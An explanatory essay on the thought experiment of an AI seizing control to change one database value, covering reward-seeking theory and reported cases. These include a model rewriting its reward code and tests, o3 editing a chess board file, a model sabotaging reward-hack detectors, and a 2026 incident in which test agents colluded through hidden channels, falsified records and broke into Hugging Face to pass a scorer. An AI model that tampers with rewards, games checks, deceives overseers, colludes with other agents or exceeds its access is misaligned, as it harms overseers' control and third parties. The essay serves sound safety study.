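# Would an AI take over the world to change one number in a database?

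## The thought experiment and the ideas behind it

In one story that researchers use to think about the risks of advanced AI, an AI takes over the world to change a single number in a database. The story draws on three ideas that people have argued over since the early 2000s: that a very capable AI might have goals people would find pointless, that nearly any goal gives an agent some reason to gather power, and that a machine could do enormous damage without wishing anyone harm.

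In the simplest version of the thought experiment, a company keeps a database of test results for the AI systems it develops. One entry, the stored value, records a particular AI's score on a test. It is 0.71, and the AI wants it to be 1. The AI has no permission to edit the database, and any engineer who noticed a false result would correct it and probably retrain the AI or shut it down. So the AI first takes control of the company's computers, then of the power supply, the communications and the institutions through which people could have intervened, and humanity loses control of its future. Once nobody can undo the change, the AI replaces the 0.71 with a 1, and after that it wants nothing more.

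The AI's own score is the natural choice of entry, but a reading from a broken thermometer would do as well.

### Goals, rewards and takeover

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. Someone who travels to see a sister wants the visit more or less for its own sake, and wants the train ticket because it makes the visit possible. The AI in the story has one terminal goal, which is for the entry to read 1. It cares about passwords, servers and governments only while they help it achieve that goal.

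Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival, resources and control. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and lists self-improvement, staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources as the usual examples. The standard illustration, which Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credits in part to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, compares an AI that wants to solve the Riemann hypothesis with one that wants paperclips. Both would have a use for all the Earth's resources. As an exception, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. Convergence is therefore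 a tendency, and any claim that it holds for a particular goal in a particular situation needs its own argument.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. If the thesis is right, an AI that computes decimals of pi would not decide that this is pointless and turn to art or human happiness merely because it grew more intelligent. Everitt and colleagues connect the thesis with David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. They adopt Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. That ability does not determine which goals to have. A reader who thinks that real intelligence includes good judgement about which goals to pursue may find this definition incomplete, but can still grant that a machine might be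 extremely good at achieving its goals. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build an AI whose goal is to change a database entry.

Reward is the number that a training process assigns to an AI's behaviour and uses to adjust the AI. If a coding model receives 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise, training makes the kinds of behaviour that earned a 1 more likely. The developers' procedure determines the reward but not the AI's goal, which could be reward, working programs, or something else. The stored value in the story may or may not be a record of reward.

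Takeover means AI systems gaining control that people can no longer reverse. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on how AI systems with the wrong goals might behave, used the word as shorthand for "total human disempowerment". The talk describes a world where AI systems already run factories and data centres, write most code, handle litigation and would fight any war. If officials in such a world ordered a data centre to shut down, the AI systems responsible ignored the order, and nobody could force them to comply, that would be takeover even if nobody was hurt. The thought experiment simplifies this picture by considering only one AI. Christiano expected a single misbehaving system to face opposition from all the others, and worried about many systems failing together.

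### Where the story comes from

The phrase "one number in a database" seems to have no single author. The story appears to combine and simplify several older examples, and the differences between them matter.

The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose terminal goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Wikipedia dates it to a description by Bostrom in 2003. According to Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, was the first to mention it, on a mailing list. The AI makes itself more intelligent so that it can produce more clips. It refuses any change to its goal because the change would lead to fewer clips. Eventually it converts the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into factories.

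Paperclips made a good example because people have so few feelings about them, but many readers took the story as a warning about careless instructions, in which somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and forgets to add a limit. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant an AI whose developers gave it some other goal, and whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to people. The example's newer name, "molecular squiggles", reflects this, since nobody would ask an AI to make them. The database story fits Yudkowsky's reading, because it is hard to imagine a developer asking an AI to falsify its own test results.

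In a 2015 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, the writer Scott Alexander changed the AI's target from objects in the world to a measurement. In the essay, an AI designed to cure cancer finds the module that determines how much cancer it has cured and sets it to the highest number its memory can represent. It then seeks more memory so that it can represent higher numbers. A superintelligent machine could get that memory by taking over all the world's computers and converting other things into computers, which Alexander pointed out would include human civilisation.

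The essay compares this machine with people who have electrodes in the reward centres of their brains. Some press the button thousands of times an hour and fiercely defend it against anyone who tries to take it away. Triggering reward directly like this, in people or machines, is usually called wireheading. Alexander went on to suggest that wireheading "may be the natural course for a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner", meaning an AI trained through reward. This claim is much stronger than the example needs, and it depends on what such training leads an AI to want.

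*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a 2022 article in The Conversation, describes a scenario very close to the database story. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and an agent that sees the box through a camera chooses actions to make the number high. The agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees, because the two have always matched. To find out, it puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees. From then on, it tries to make the camera see a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera, and using more energy can always make such damage a little less likely, so the agent ends up competing with humanity for all the energy on Earth. This conclusion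 depends on several assumptions, including that an agent could acquire this much power and that it would beat people in a direct contest.

By then, a database had also appeared in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). In it, the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagined an AI called Alex that tampers with its evaluators' software so that clicking "thumbs down" records a "thumbs up" in a database. Cotra was unsure whether Alex would do such things, or how often. Alex would make the edit as one of several ways to get reward, whereas in the database story the edit itself is the AI's goal.

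Christiano came closer to that in the 2023 talk, mentioning survival, paper clips and "a number in a reward register" in passing as arbitrary things that a system might end up caring about. The list describes AIs that behave well in training only so that training won't change their goals. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, Christiano drew a similar distinction between AIs that try to seize the physical process by which people provide reward and AIs that want something potentially unrelated to reward. A stored value could be the goal in either case, since an AI might want it because it records reward or for its own sake.

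By August 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had used a version of the story as an objection in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. He imagined an AI that receives a very hard assignment and breaks into the servers of its developer, OpenAI, to give itself a high score, and he asked why it would not stop there. Greenblatt, who researches AI safety, gave several reasons why it might go further. One was that the AI might care about some broader objective, so editing the reward would not satisfy it. That reply changes the AI's goal, so it leaves open what an AI would do if it wanted only the number.

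### Three claims in one story

A person could accept or reject each of the story's claims separately, although they tend to arrive together.

One idea behind the thought experiment is that a capable AI could have a goal that is worthless to us. This is an extreme case of the orthogonality thesis, and it is where many listeners first balk. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* from September 2026, Patel admitted to having found it "so silly" that an AI would commit serious crimes for a better test score, until an incident that year changed Patel's mind. The reaction is natural, but it is poor evidence because a goal that sounds silly to people, who care little about it, could still matter enough to an AI to determine its choices.

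Another claim is that a small goal could call for large means. This doesn't follow from the goal being worthless. A collector who wants one common stamp just buys it, and an AI that cared only about the entry could likewise change it and cause no further trouble. The argument for a takeover needs further premises about the AI's situation: that people would reverse the edit, that the AI cares about what happens afterwards, that controlling the world would protect the entry better than any easier method, and that the AI has a fair chance of gaining that control. Instrumental convergence makes these premises more plausible but doesn't establish them. This is arguably the weakest step in the argument and the one that most needs examining.

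The remaining claim is that an AI could do great harm without malice, just as a construction crew that drains a pond has nothing against the frogs. The Alignment Forum page makes the stronger claim that a general AI not specifically programmed to be benevolent would be almost as dangerous as one designed to be malevolent. That seems right only for an AI with both the power to do harm and some reason to use it, so the stronger claim depends on the claim about large means. The weaker claim needs little defense. The AI's goal does not involve people, and they enter its plans only because they can edit databases and switch off computers. This leaves open how badly they would fare, since taking away someone's ability to change an entry is different from killing them.

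### Why a number and not paperclips

Let *U* stand for how well the world satisfies the AI's terminal goal. For the paperclip maximiser, *U* = *n*, the number of paperclips. Twice as much steel means twice as many paperclips and twice the *U*, so the AI never has enough.

For the AI in the database story, *U* = 1 if the entry holds the right value and *U* = 0 if it does not. A database typically keeps such a number in eight bytes. Once the entry is right, more steel, more memory or more energy adds nothing to *U*. An AI that is unsure how things will turn out would go by the expected value of *U*, and if *p* is the probability that the entry holds the right value, that comes to

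*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The goal itself uses almost no resources, so this AI has a reason to seek power only if power would affect *p*. Power might let it make the edit in the first place, or stop someone or something from undoing the edit later.

The paperclip maximiser has two motives for taking over, raw material and security. It would want the Earth's iron even if everyone left it alone, so the example does not show how much each motive matters. Alexander's cancer-curing AI is a mixed case. Its goal is only a number, but a number with no upper limit takes ever more memory to store, and so ever more matter. If the number is capped at 1, as in the example of the box and the camera, security is the only motive left.

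Using a single stored number makes the thought experiment clearer but somewhat less plausible. A forum question titled *Artificial intelligence wireheading* asks why a superintelligent agent would turn the world into paperclips when it could increment its reward number directly. This objection is even stronger when the goal is a fixed stored value, because one write operation achieves it. Whether the AI then has anything left to do depends on who or what might interfere with the value, and on how long the AI cares about it. An AI that already had permission to edit the entry, and that cared only about the moment of writing, would have no reason to take control of anything else.

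## How training could make a stored number the goal

If an AI ever had a database entry as its terminal goal, that goal would most likely be a by-product of training, because training links an AI's behaviour to a recorded number. Researchers have argued about how likely this is since at least 2022, and much of the argument is about what a reward does to a model.

### One turn of the loop

Developers usually train a large language model first to predict text and then to imitate what people do. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. As Christiano described it in the 2023 talk, the model proposes actions, and the developers carry them out, measure what happens and set the reward based on how much they like the results.

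Take a coding model that has to repair a broken program. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use a setup much like this, in which the reward is the number of tests the program passes plus a grade from a second model. One turn of the loop goes as follows:

1. The model reads the program and writes a change to it.
2. Software runs the changed program on ten tests, and the second model grades the code.
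3. The training software adds the two results, holds the sum in memory and usually writes a copy to a log file.
4. An optimiser reads the sum and slightly adjusts the model's internal parameters, so that changes like this one become more likely if the sum was high and less likely if it was low.

The model need not be shown this number, even though it is called a "reward". The optimiser uses it once to adjust the model slightly, and training continues with the next task. The number may then be saved in a log or discarded.

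The adjustment is easiest to see when the model has only two ways of doing a task, A and B, and chooses A with probability *p*. If A earns *a* on average and B earns *b*, the expected reward is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The most common family of training methods, policy gradients, moves the model in the direction that raises this quantity fastest. The push towards A (strictly, on the logarithm of the odds of choosing A) is then proportional to

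*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

The push is zero when A and B earn the same reward, so training favors neither. It is weak when the model rarely tries A, even if A earns far more. At *p* = 0.001 it is about 250 times weaker than at *p* = 0.5. A good deal of the disagreement about AI goals stems from one of these two facts, although the formula is only a sketch, because real models have billions of parameters and what they learn on one task affects how they act on others.

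### Result, score and reward

In the coding example, the intended result is a program that works. A score is whatever a grader awards, and the grader can be a set of tests, a person or another model. The reward is the number the optimiser uses, here the sum of two scores. Training works because the three usually improve together, but one can improve without the others.

Developers often test a finished model and record a score that no optimiser uses. The 0.71 in the thought experiment could be such a score. If so, an AI that cared about it would have extended a concern with scores to a record that played no part in its training.

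Suppose that one of the ten tests is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. A model whose goal is a working program fails that test, while a model with almost any other goal that depends on scoring well passes it. Even a remote goal, such as making paperclips decades from now, can depend on scoring well, because developers tend to retrain or discard models with poor scores.

| What the model wants | Faced with a faulty test | Given access to an unguarded log file |
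|---|---|---|
| A working program | Fails it | Leaves the log alone |
| The grader's approval | Passes it | Leaves the log alone, unless the grader relies on it |
| A high number in the log | Passes it | Edits the log |
| Paperclips, decades from now | Passes it | Edits the log only if that helps it stay in use |

As long as the tests are sound and the log is out of reach, all four models write the same program and earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an older and simpler case, in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and no one could have told the difference from its training record.

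Passing the faulty test with code that handles that one case specially is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward or score in a way the designers did not intend. Editing the log is reward tampering, a kind of reward hacking that interferes with the process that computes or records the reward. Both are behaviours, whereas score-seeking is a disposition to pursue a high grade, or some proxy for it, over the result that the grade is supposed to measure. Researchers often call a score-seeking model a reward-seeker, although *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) uses that name for a model that targets its grader's judgements, which need not involve caring about any number.

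### Cotra's argument

In Cotra's 2022 essay, a company called Magma trains the fictional model Alex on a wide range of tasks, from mathematics puzzles to business advice, and people supply much of the reward. Cotra assumes that Magma is racing to build the most capable model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can automate scientific research, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety measures, such as penalising bad behaviour when somebody finds it. She asks what would follow if these assumptions were true, without claiming that they all are.

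A model this capable would understand its own situation, because it would have read about machine learning, practised it, and received constant feedback from people. Cotra compares Alex with a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who becomes a partner.

Alex would also notice that its graders make mistakes, such as marking down a true answer because they hold a false belief. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by keeping quiet about it. Today's evaluators are presumably wrong about some things too. A model that offers whatever will look best gets more reward than an honest one in those cases, and the same reward in all others. Cotra calls this policy "playing the training game". While people are in control, it mostly involves doing good work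 and appearing safe, with some manipulation when that increases its reward.

Magma could hire more thoughtful evaluators, set traps, or lower rewards retroactively when it discovers bad behaviour. Each of these would reduce the number of cases in which dishonesty earns more reward. Even if that number fell to zero, honesty would only earn as much as playing the game, so the difference *a* − *b* would be zero and training would not favour the honest model.

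Cotra's argument covers more motives than a desire for reward. A model that wanted to help people, or one with some strange goal of its own, would also have had to play the training game, or training would have pushed it away from acting on that goal. Cotra grants that a drive to be helpful might form early, when Alex understands little and helpfulness earns reward. But curiosity or a liking for speed would earn reward then too, and Alex's later behaviour would not show which of these drives had formed.

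Even "wanting reward" could mean several things. Cotra mentions wanting the number that ends up next to an episode in Magma's data centre, wanting certain people to enter a high number, and wanting certain people to believe that Alex is doing well. Only the first is a stored value. Cotra treats the differences as minor because a powerful enough AI could secure most of these by force, but they matter for the database story because forging an entry would do nothing for an AI that wanted people to believe in its work.

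Cotra argues more convincingly about a model's behaviour than about its motives. The argument shows that a model could get more reward by appearing good than by being good if it understands its graders and can recognise their mistakes. Cotra acknowledges that training might not find this policy. Whether it does depends partly on what the model happens to try.

### Christiano's fork

Punishing bad behaviour, the natural response, may not prevent it. Christiano considered a model that wrecks a server and then gets a low reward from a person. The model might learn not to do such things, or it might learn that when it does, it must make sure nobody can go back and lower its reward. Either policy avoids the penalty, and Christiano said it was very unclear which one training would produce.

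To see why, suppose that cheating adds 1 to the reward if nobody notices and subtracts 5 if somebody does, and that people would notice 90 out of 100 attempts. A model that always cheats gets 10 − 450 = −440, one that never cheats gets 0, and one that cheats only in the ten cases people would miss gets 10. The penalty therefore strongly discourages indiscriminate cheating but leaves careful cheating with a small advantage over honesty. Careful cheating is harder, though, because the model has to tell the ten cases from the ninety, and mistakenly cheating in two of the ninety would cancel its entire gain. A mediocre model may well do better by staying honest, which is one reason to worry more about the fork as models improve.

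Christiano also concluded that warning signs could stop even if a model would still join a takeover. Short of a takeover, a model can flatter people, exploit tests, falsify logs or compromise a server. If it cares about the reward it will have after people have finished correcting the record, each of these is a mistake whenever people would eventually notice. Such a model might do a few of these things, work out that people respond to each one with closer checks, and then stop. An observer could not easily distinguish it from a model that had learned to behave.

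In the August 2026 conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel defended the optimistic view by comparing AIs to children. Parents punish children for breaking rules, and most children come to accept the rules rather than waiting until their parents can no longer enforce them. Greenblatt answered that children have social instincts from evolution, and that AIs go through so many more training episodes that they can learn very specific ways of cheating. Patel replied that developers also put far more pressure on AIs to behave well, and can make millions of copies of a model and watch how it acts in staged situations, which no parent can do. Both points seem right. Greenblatt accepted that punishment teaches some general honesty, but thought the outcome depends on how strong this effect is compared with that of undetected cheating, which training reinforces.

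The fork also applies to score-seeking. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a model that wants only a high reward on its current task is probably noticeable at first, because developers could honestly offer it control of its own reward inside a sealed environment, and it would have strong reason to accept if it believed them. Training the model to refuse might remove the motive, but it might also teach the model to distrust such offers, or leave it with a motive that is harder to detect, such as wanting to keep its influence over how the AI behaves once in use, even if that means less reward now.

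### Turner's objection

This scenario centers on a model that wants reward, but Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that researchers had no good reason to expect such a model. In Turner's account, reward changes a model by strengthening the computations that led to the reward, but does not specify what the model should value.

Turner gives the example of eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts that came before it more likely in similar situations: the shop is nearby, it will be fun to see everyone, the slice is close enough to bite. Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward, so the person comes to like pizza and company. If the person had been thinking about how eating would activate the brain's reward circuitry, that thought would have become more likely too. Turner recognises this as one path to wireheading,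 but sees no reason to think it is the usual one.

The same argument applies to machines. A trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns what the button does. It still has no reason to press it, because its training hasn't strengthened any thoughts about the button. Pressing it would also make the robot care about buttons instead of tidying up, which is bad by its current standards. Instrumental convergence therefore counts against the database story, because an agent that protects its current goals has a reason to leave its own reward alone. In a footnote, Turner reports that the researcher Quintin Pope remarked that the robot might still want to control the button so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values. The robot would then guard the reward mechanism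 without caring whether the number was high.

Training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Turner pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object there, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

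Turner thought reward could become a goal, and expected generally intelligent agents to care about it to some lesser degree. A note from 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradients, methods in which the model does not plan by predicting rewards. Turner also had not yet worked out what changes when reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned from a great deal of text, as it does for today's leading models.

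### Replies

Some systems choose actions by predicting how much reward each would bring and taking the one with the highest prediction. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions a reply to Turner in which Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's objection has much less force against a system that plans this way. But such a system maximises its own prediction of reward, which may not match the number in the log.

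The second limit matters more for current AI. Turner's robot had no thoughts about the button for reward to strengthen, but a language model has read about rewards, graders and hidden tests before reinforcement learning begins. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that already reasoned explicitly about reward when it entered alignment training, the stage meant to make it behave well. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined this kind of reasoning, and the version OpenAI published found that it increased while o3 and newer models trained for capability. In the formula, the chance that a model will try to work out what the grader will reward is now far above 0.001.

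Training on a wide variety of tasks may encourage score-seeking, because a habit of asking how the work will be graded is useful in almost all of them, while a trick for passing tests helps only in those that have tests. *Physics of RL* formalises this advantage, which exists only if strengthening the habit in one kind of task strengthens it in others. Mallen and Shlegeris expect something similar but also describe an alternative they call a kludge, a collection of narrow motives that together earn a high reward. If developers compute reward in only a few ways, one narrow motive for each would be enough, and the model would not need a general interest in reward.

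Greenblatt's account on the Dwarkesh Podcast has elements of both. Greenblatt said that models now actively think about graders because several years of reinforcement learning have made the idea of pleasing a grader far more salient to them. As a result, they develop drives towards something close to what training reinforced, which might be reward itself, a notion of score, or what the grader would have rewarded. A model may go to great lengths to cheat in one setting but have little urge to do so in another, depending on what earned reward in similar cases. Greenblatt's mechanism is much the same as Turner's, in which reward strengthens the thoughts that precede it, but unlike in 2022, those thoughts are now often about graders.

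A model can think about a grader without wanting its approval, just as a student might think about the examiner only because the question is ambiguous. In the dispute over *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side argues that any capable language model will consider where its input came from, and that researchers are reading too much into this. The other side replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cites the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. Changes in behaviour are better evidence than remarks in a model's reasoning, but they also don't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

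### Which of these goals concern a stored value

Most motives that training could produce would not make a stored number the goal. A false record doesn't help a model whose goal is a working program, and a model that seeks approval is aiming for a favourable judgement, which the record only reflects. Motives close to approval currently have the best support, though. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment in current models as somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a family of motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations. Score-seeking in this loose sense is plausible, and some models probably have a patchy version of it already.

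A model might have the narrower goal of raising the number that the optimiser reads. Redwood Research imagines a model that would use a bug to overwrite this number, even if the tests still failed and the log still showed a low reward. Training would reinforce this behaviour because the optimiser would use the forged number to update the model. This goal does concern a stored value, but a short-lived one, since the optimiser soon reads it and goes on to the next.

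The entry in the database story is more like the number in the log, but Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that training would make that number the goal. While a model can't edit the log, it can raise the logged number only by earning a high reward, so training strengthens its motive to raise the number. Once the model can edit the log directly, the optimiser still reads the original, lower number, so the edit does not strengthen the motive behind it. That motive could therefore survive training only if the model rarely had the chance to edit the log, or held off when it did. This seems possible but less likely than a drive for approval, and none of the evidence about graders specifically supports it.

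Training could still produce an unrelated goal that happens to be a stored value, such as Christiano's number in a reward register. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a vast number of long-term goals would give a model a reason to score well, which makes it more likely that training ends up with one of them. But a model with such a goal has to keep reasoning that a good score serves its real purpose. Redwood Research suggests that this extra step might fade if training never requires it, leaving a model that simply seeks reward. And if training did produce an unrelated goal, it would be very unlikely to be one particular database entry, because so many other goals are possible.

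An AI like the one in the story would also have to care about its entry for a very long time. Redwood Research's standard reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. It doesn't care what is in the record afterwards.

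## What AI systems have done to raise their scores

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a language model the chance to rewrite the code that calculated its reward. Few experiments have come closer to the database story. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that had learned minor forms of flattery and cheating would go on to tamper with its reward without being trained to.

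### A model that could edit its own reward

The researchers trained the model on a sequence of tasks that they had deliberately left open to cheating, starting with the mildest:

1. The model answers political questions, and earns more reward if it agrees with the views that the user seems to hold.
2. The model looks up a poor rating of the user's poem, and earns more reward if it tells the user that the rating was good.
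3. The model works through a checklist that it cannot finish, and earns more reward if it alters the checklist so that unfinished items count as done.

For the final test, the researchers put the model in a folder with a mock copy of its own training code, including the file that computed its reward, and asked it how many more training steps to run. They did not ask it to change the reward and had never trained it to do so.

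The model rewrote its reward 45 times in 32,768 attempts, or about once in 730. In seven of those cases, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful, without the sequence of tasks, never tampered in 100,000 attempts. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance does not explain the difference. Retraining the first model to stop flattering people in the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not end it. Adding ordinary training in harmless behaviour did not prevent it either.

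The seven cases are the most interesting for the thought experiment, because the model changed a number and then dealt with something that might have led people to change it back. But they are seven cases in more than 32,000, from a model whose trainers had rewarded it for progressively worse cheating, so the rate doesn't show how often models did this in ordinary training at the time. We also can't tell from the edits what the model wanted. It may only have been continuing a pattern from the checklist task, where altering a file was the way to do well.

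Models soon cheated at much higher rates in a chess experiment, without any special training. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they had no hope of beating. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, in some cases by editing the file that stored the position on the board. It never won a game fairly. The older o1-preview tried something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

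In this experiment, the models changed a stored value to get a result, and they needed only access to the file. The edit was enough because nobody was going to restore the position. The models had been told to win, so the experiment is better evidence about the means models will use than about what they want when nobody has given them a goal.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic's next major study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), used tasks from real training instead of invented ones. The researchers added documents about ways to cheat at programming to a pretrained model's training text. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew to be exploitable.

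The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on every misalignment test, although the training had not rewarded this. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to look well-behaved while hiding other aims. When they had it work on the study's own code, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately sabotaged the work 12% of the time. The detectors it built were only 65% as effective as those from an ordinary model.

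Standard safety training, which mostly uses conversations, made the model behave well in conversations but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three other remedies did better. Two were stopping the cheating, for example by penalising it, and making the safety training more varied. The third and most surprising, called inoculation prompting, was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model then cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

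These results fit the database story poorly, because the AI in the story cares only about its number, whereas this model also began to misbehave in ways that earned it no reward. It might have sabotaged a detector so that it could go on cheating, or because it had come to see itself as the kind of AI that misbehaves. The inoculation result favours the second explanation, because the model earned its reward by the same cheating in both cases and only the meaning of the cheating differed. A developer who reinforces reward hacking may end up with a model that behaves badly in general rather than one that wants a number.

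### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing them, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, to get a passing score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public account of their behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned.

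The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a target program to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 7 July, intending each to work in isolation. Their instructions were to use only the designated weakness, with a warning that any other approach would fail.

Several conditions made trouble more likely. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and left off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues describe as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Some agents had enough budget to run for days. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks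 were impossible to solve by the permitted route. Nobody intended this, and the agents didn't know it when they started.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of the impossible tasks found that it could leave messages where agents in other sandboxes would see them. Other agents soon answered. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this channel.

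Within an hour of the first message, one agent had proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the target, and within four hours another had confirmed that it worked. Cotra explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents could have stopped then, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a second AI would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly.

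The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Dozens or hundreds of them worked on each of several projects, which included swapping the impossible targets for easier ones, falsifying the record of their actions, and interfering with the grading. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. The projects had mixed results during the period Wijk and colleagues studied. About 7% of the agents in their data falsified parts of their records, though every case the investigators found was a small trial.

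The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project of this work. Some agents hoped that data stored there would show how the scorer worked, and on 10 July one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in, and about 700 took part in total. By the morning of 12 July they had reached private databases and code.

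Most of the agents stopped at about the same time, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

According to OpenAI's later report, which Patel and Cotra discussed on the podcast, agents kept attacking the company's internal networks until 19 July and gained full administrative control of a research cluster. These agents apparently included newer models, and they had found their predecessors' messages. Their activity was so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff noticed and quickly shut them down.

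### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer, whether in its code, in information about it or in direct access to it. They also found that 89 were interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. When the investigators counted only each agent's main motive, about 60% wanted to understand or obtain the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records. These findings support OpenAI's first description of the models as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" better than they support its claim, in the same statement, that the models were intent on finding solutions to the test.

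These figures may be unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did the classification, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. The two leading motives were also often hard to tell apart. Still, the sequence of events supports the same conclusion, since agents that already knew how to produce any flag had little need for an answer key.

In *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in July, before the investigators published their findings, that the models had never strayed from their assignment and had only pursued it in an unexpected way. The agents did not invent an unrelated goal, but the assignment was to exploit a program through one particular weakness, and many agents had concluded that this was impossible. The only goal left to them was to get the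 scorer to pass them anyway. This is fairly pure score-seeking, at least for as long as the tasks lasted.

Most of the agents pursued the attack knowing it was out of bounds. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Across all the records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

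The agents' behavior resembles the database story mainly in how their effort grew. A correct flag was available on the first night, and almost everything they did afterwards, including attacking another company, was meant to keep it from being disqualified. In the thought experiment's notation, they were trying to raise *p*, the probability that the result would stand. The score they were pursuing played no part in training, which may also be true of the 0.71 in the database. When Patel asked on the podcast why they cared about the score, Cotra answered that a model that tried hard only during training would be of little use, and that developers would have discarded it.

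But the agents did not act as though each had its own score as a terminal goal. Many took serious risks with their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Some of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and believed the scorer would fail them for it. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. The agent that first suggested one of these risky experiments, however, backed out of its own when it judged the danger to its score too great. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents, and something like loyalty to the group may have motivated them alongside the score.

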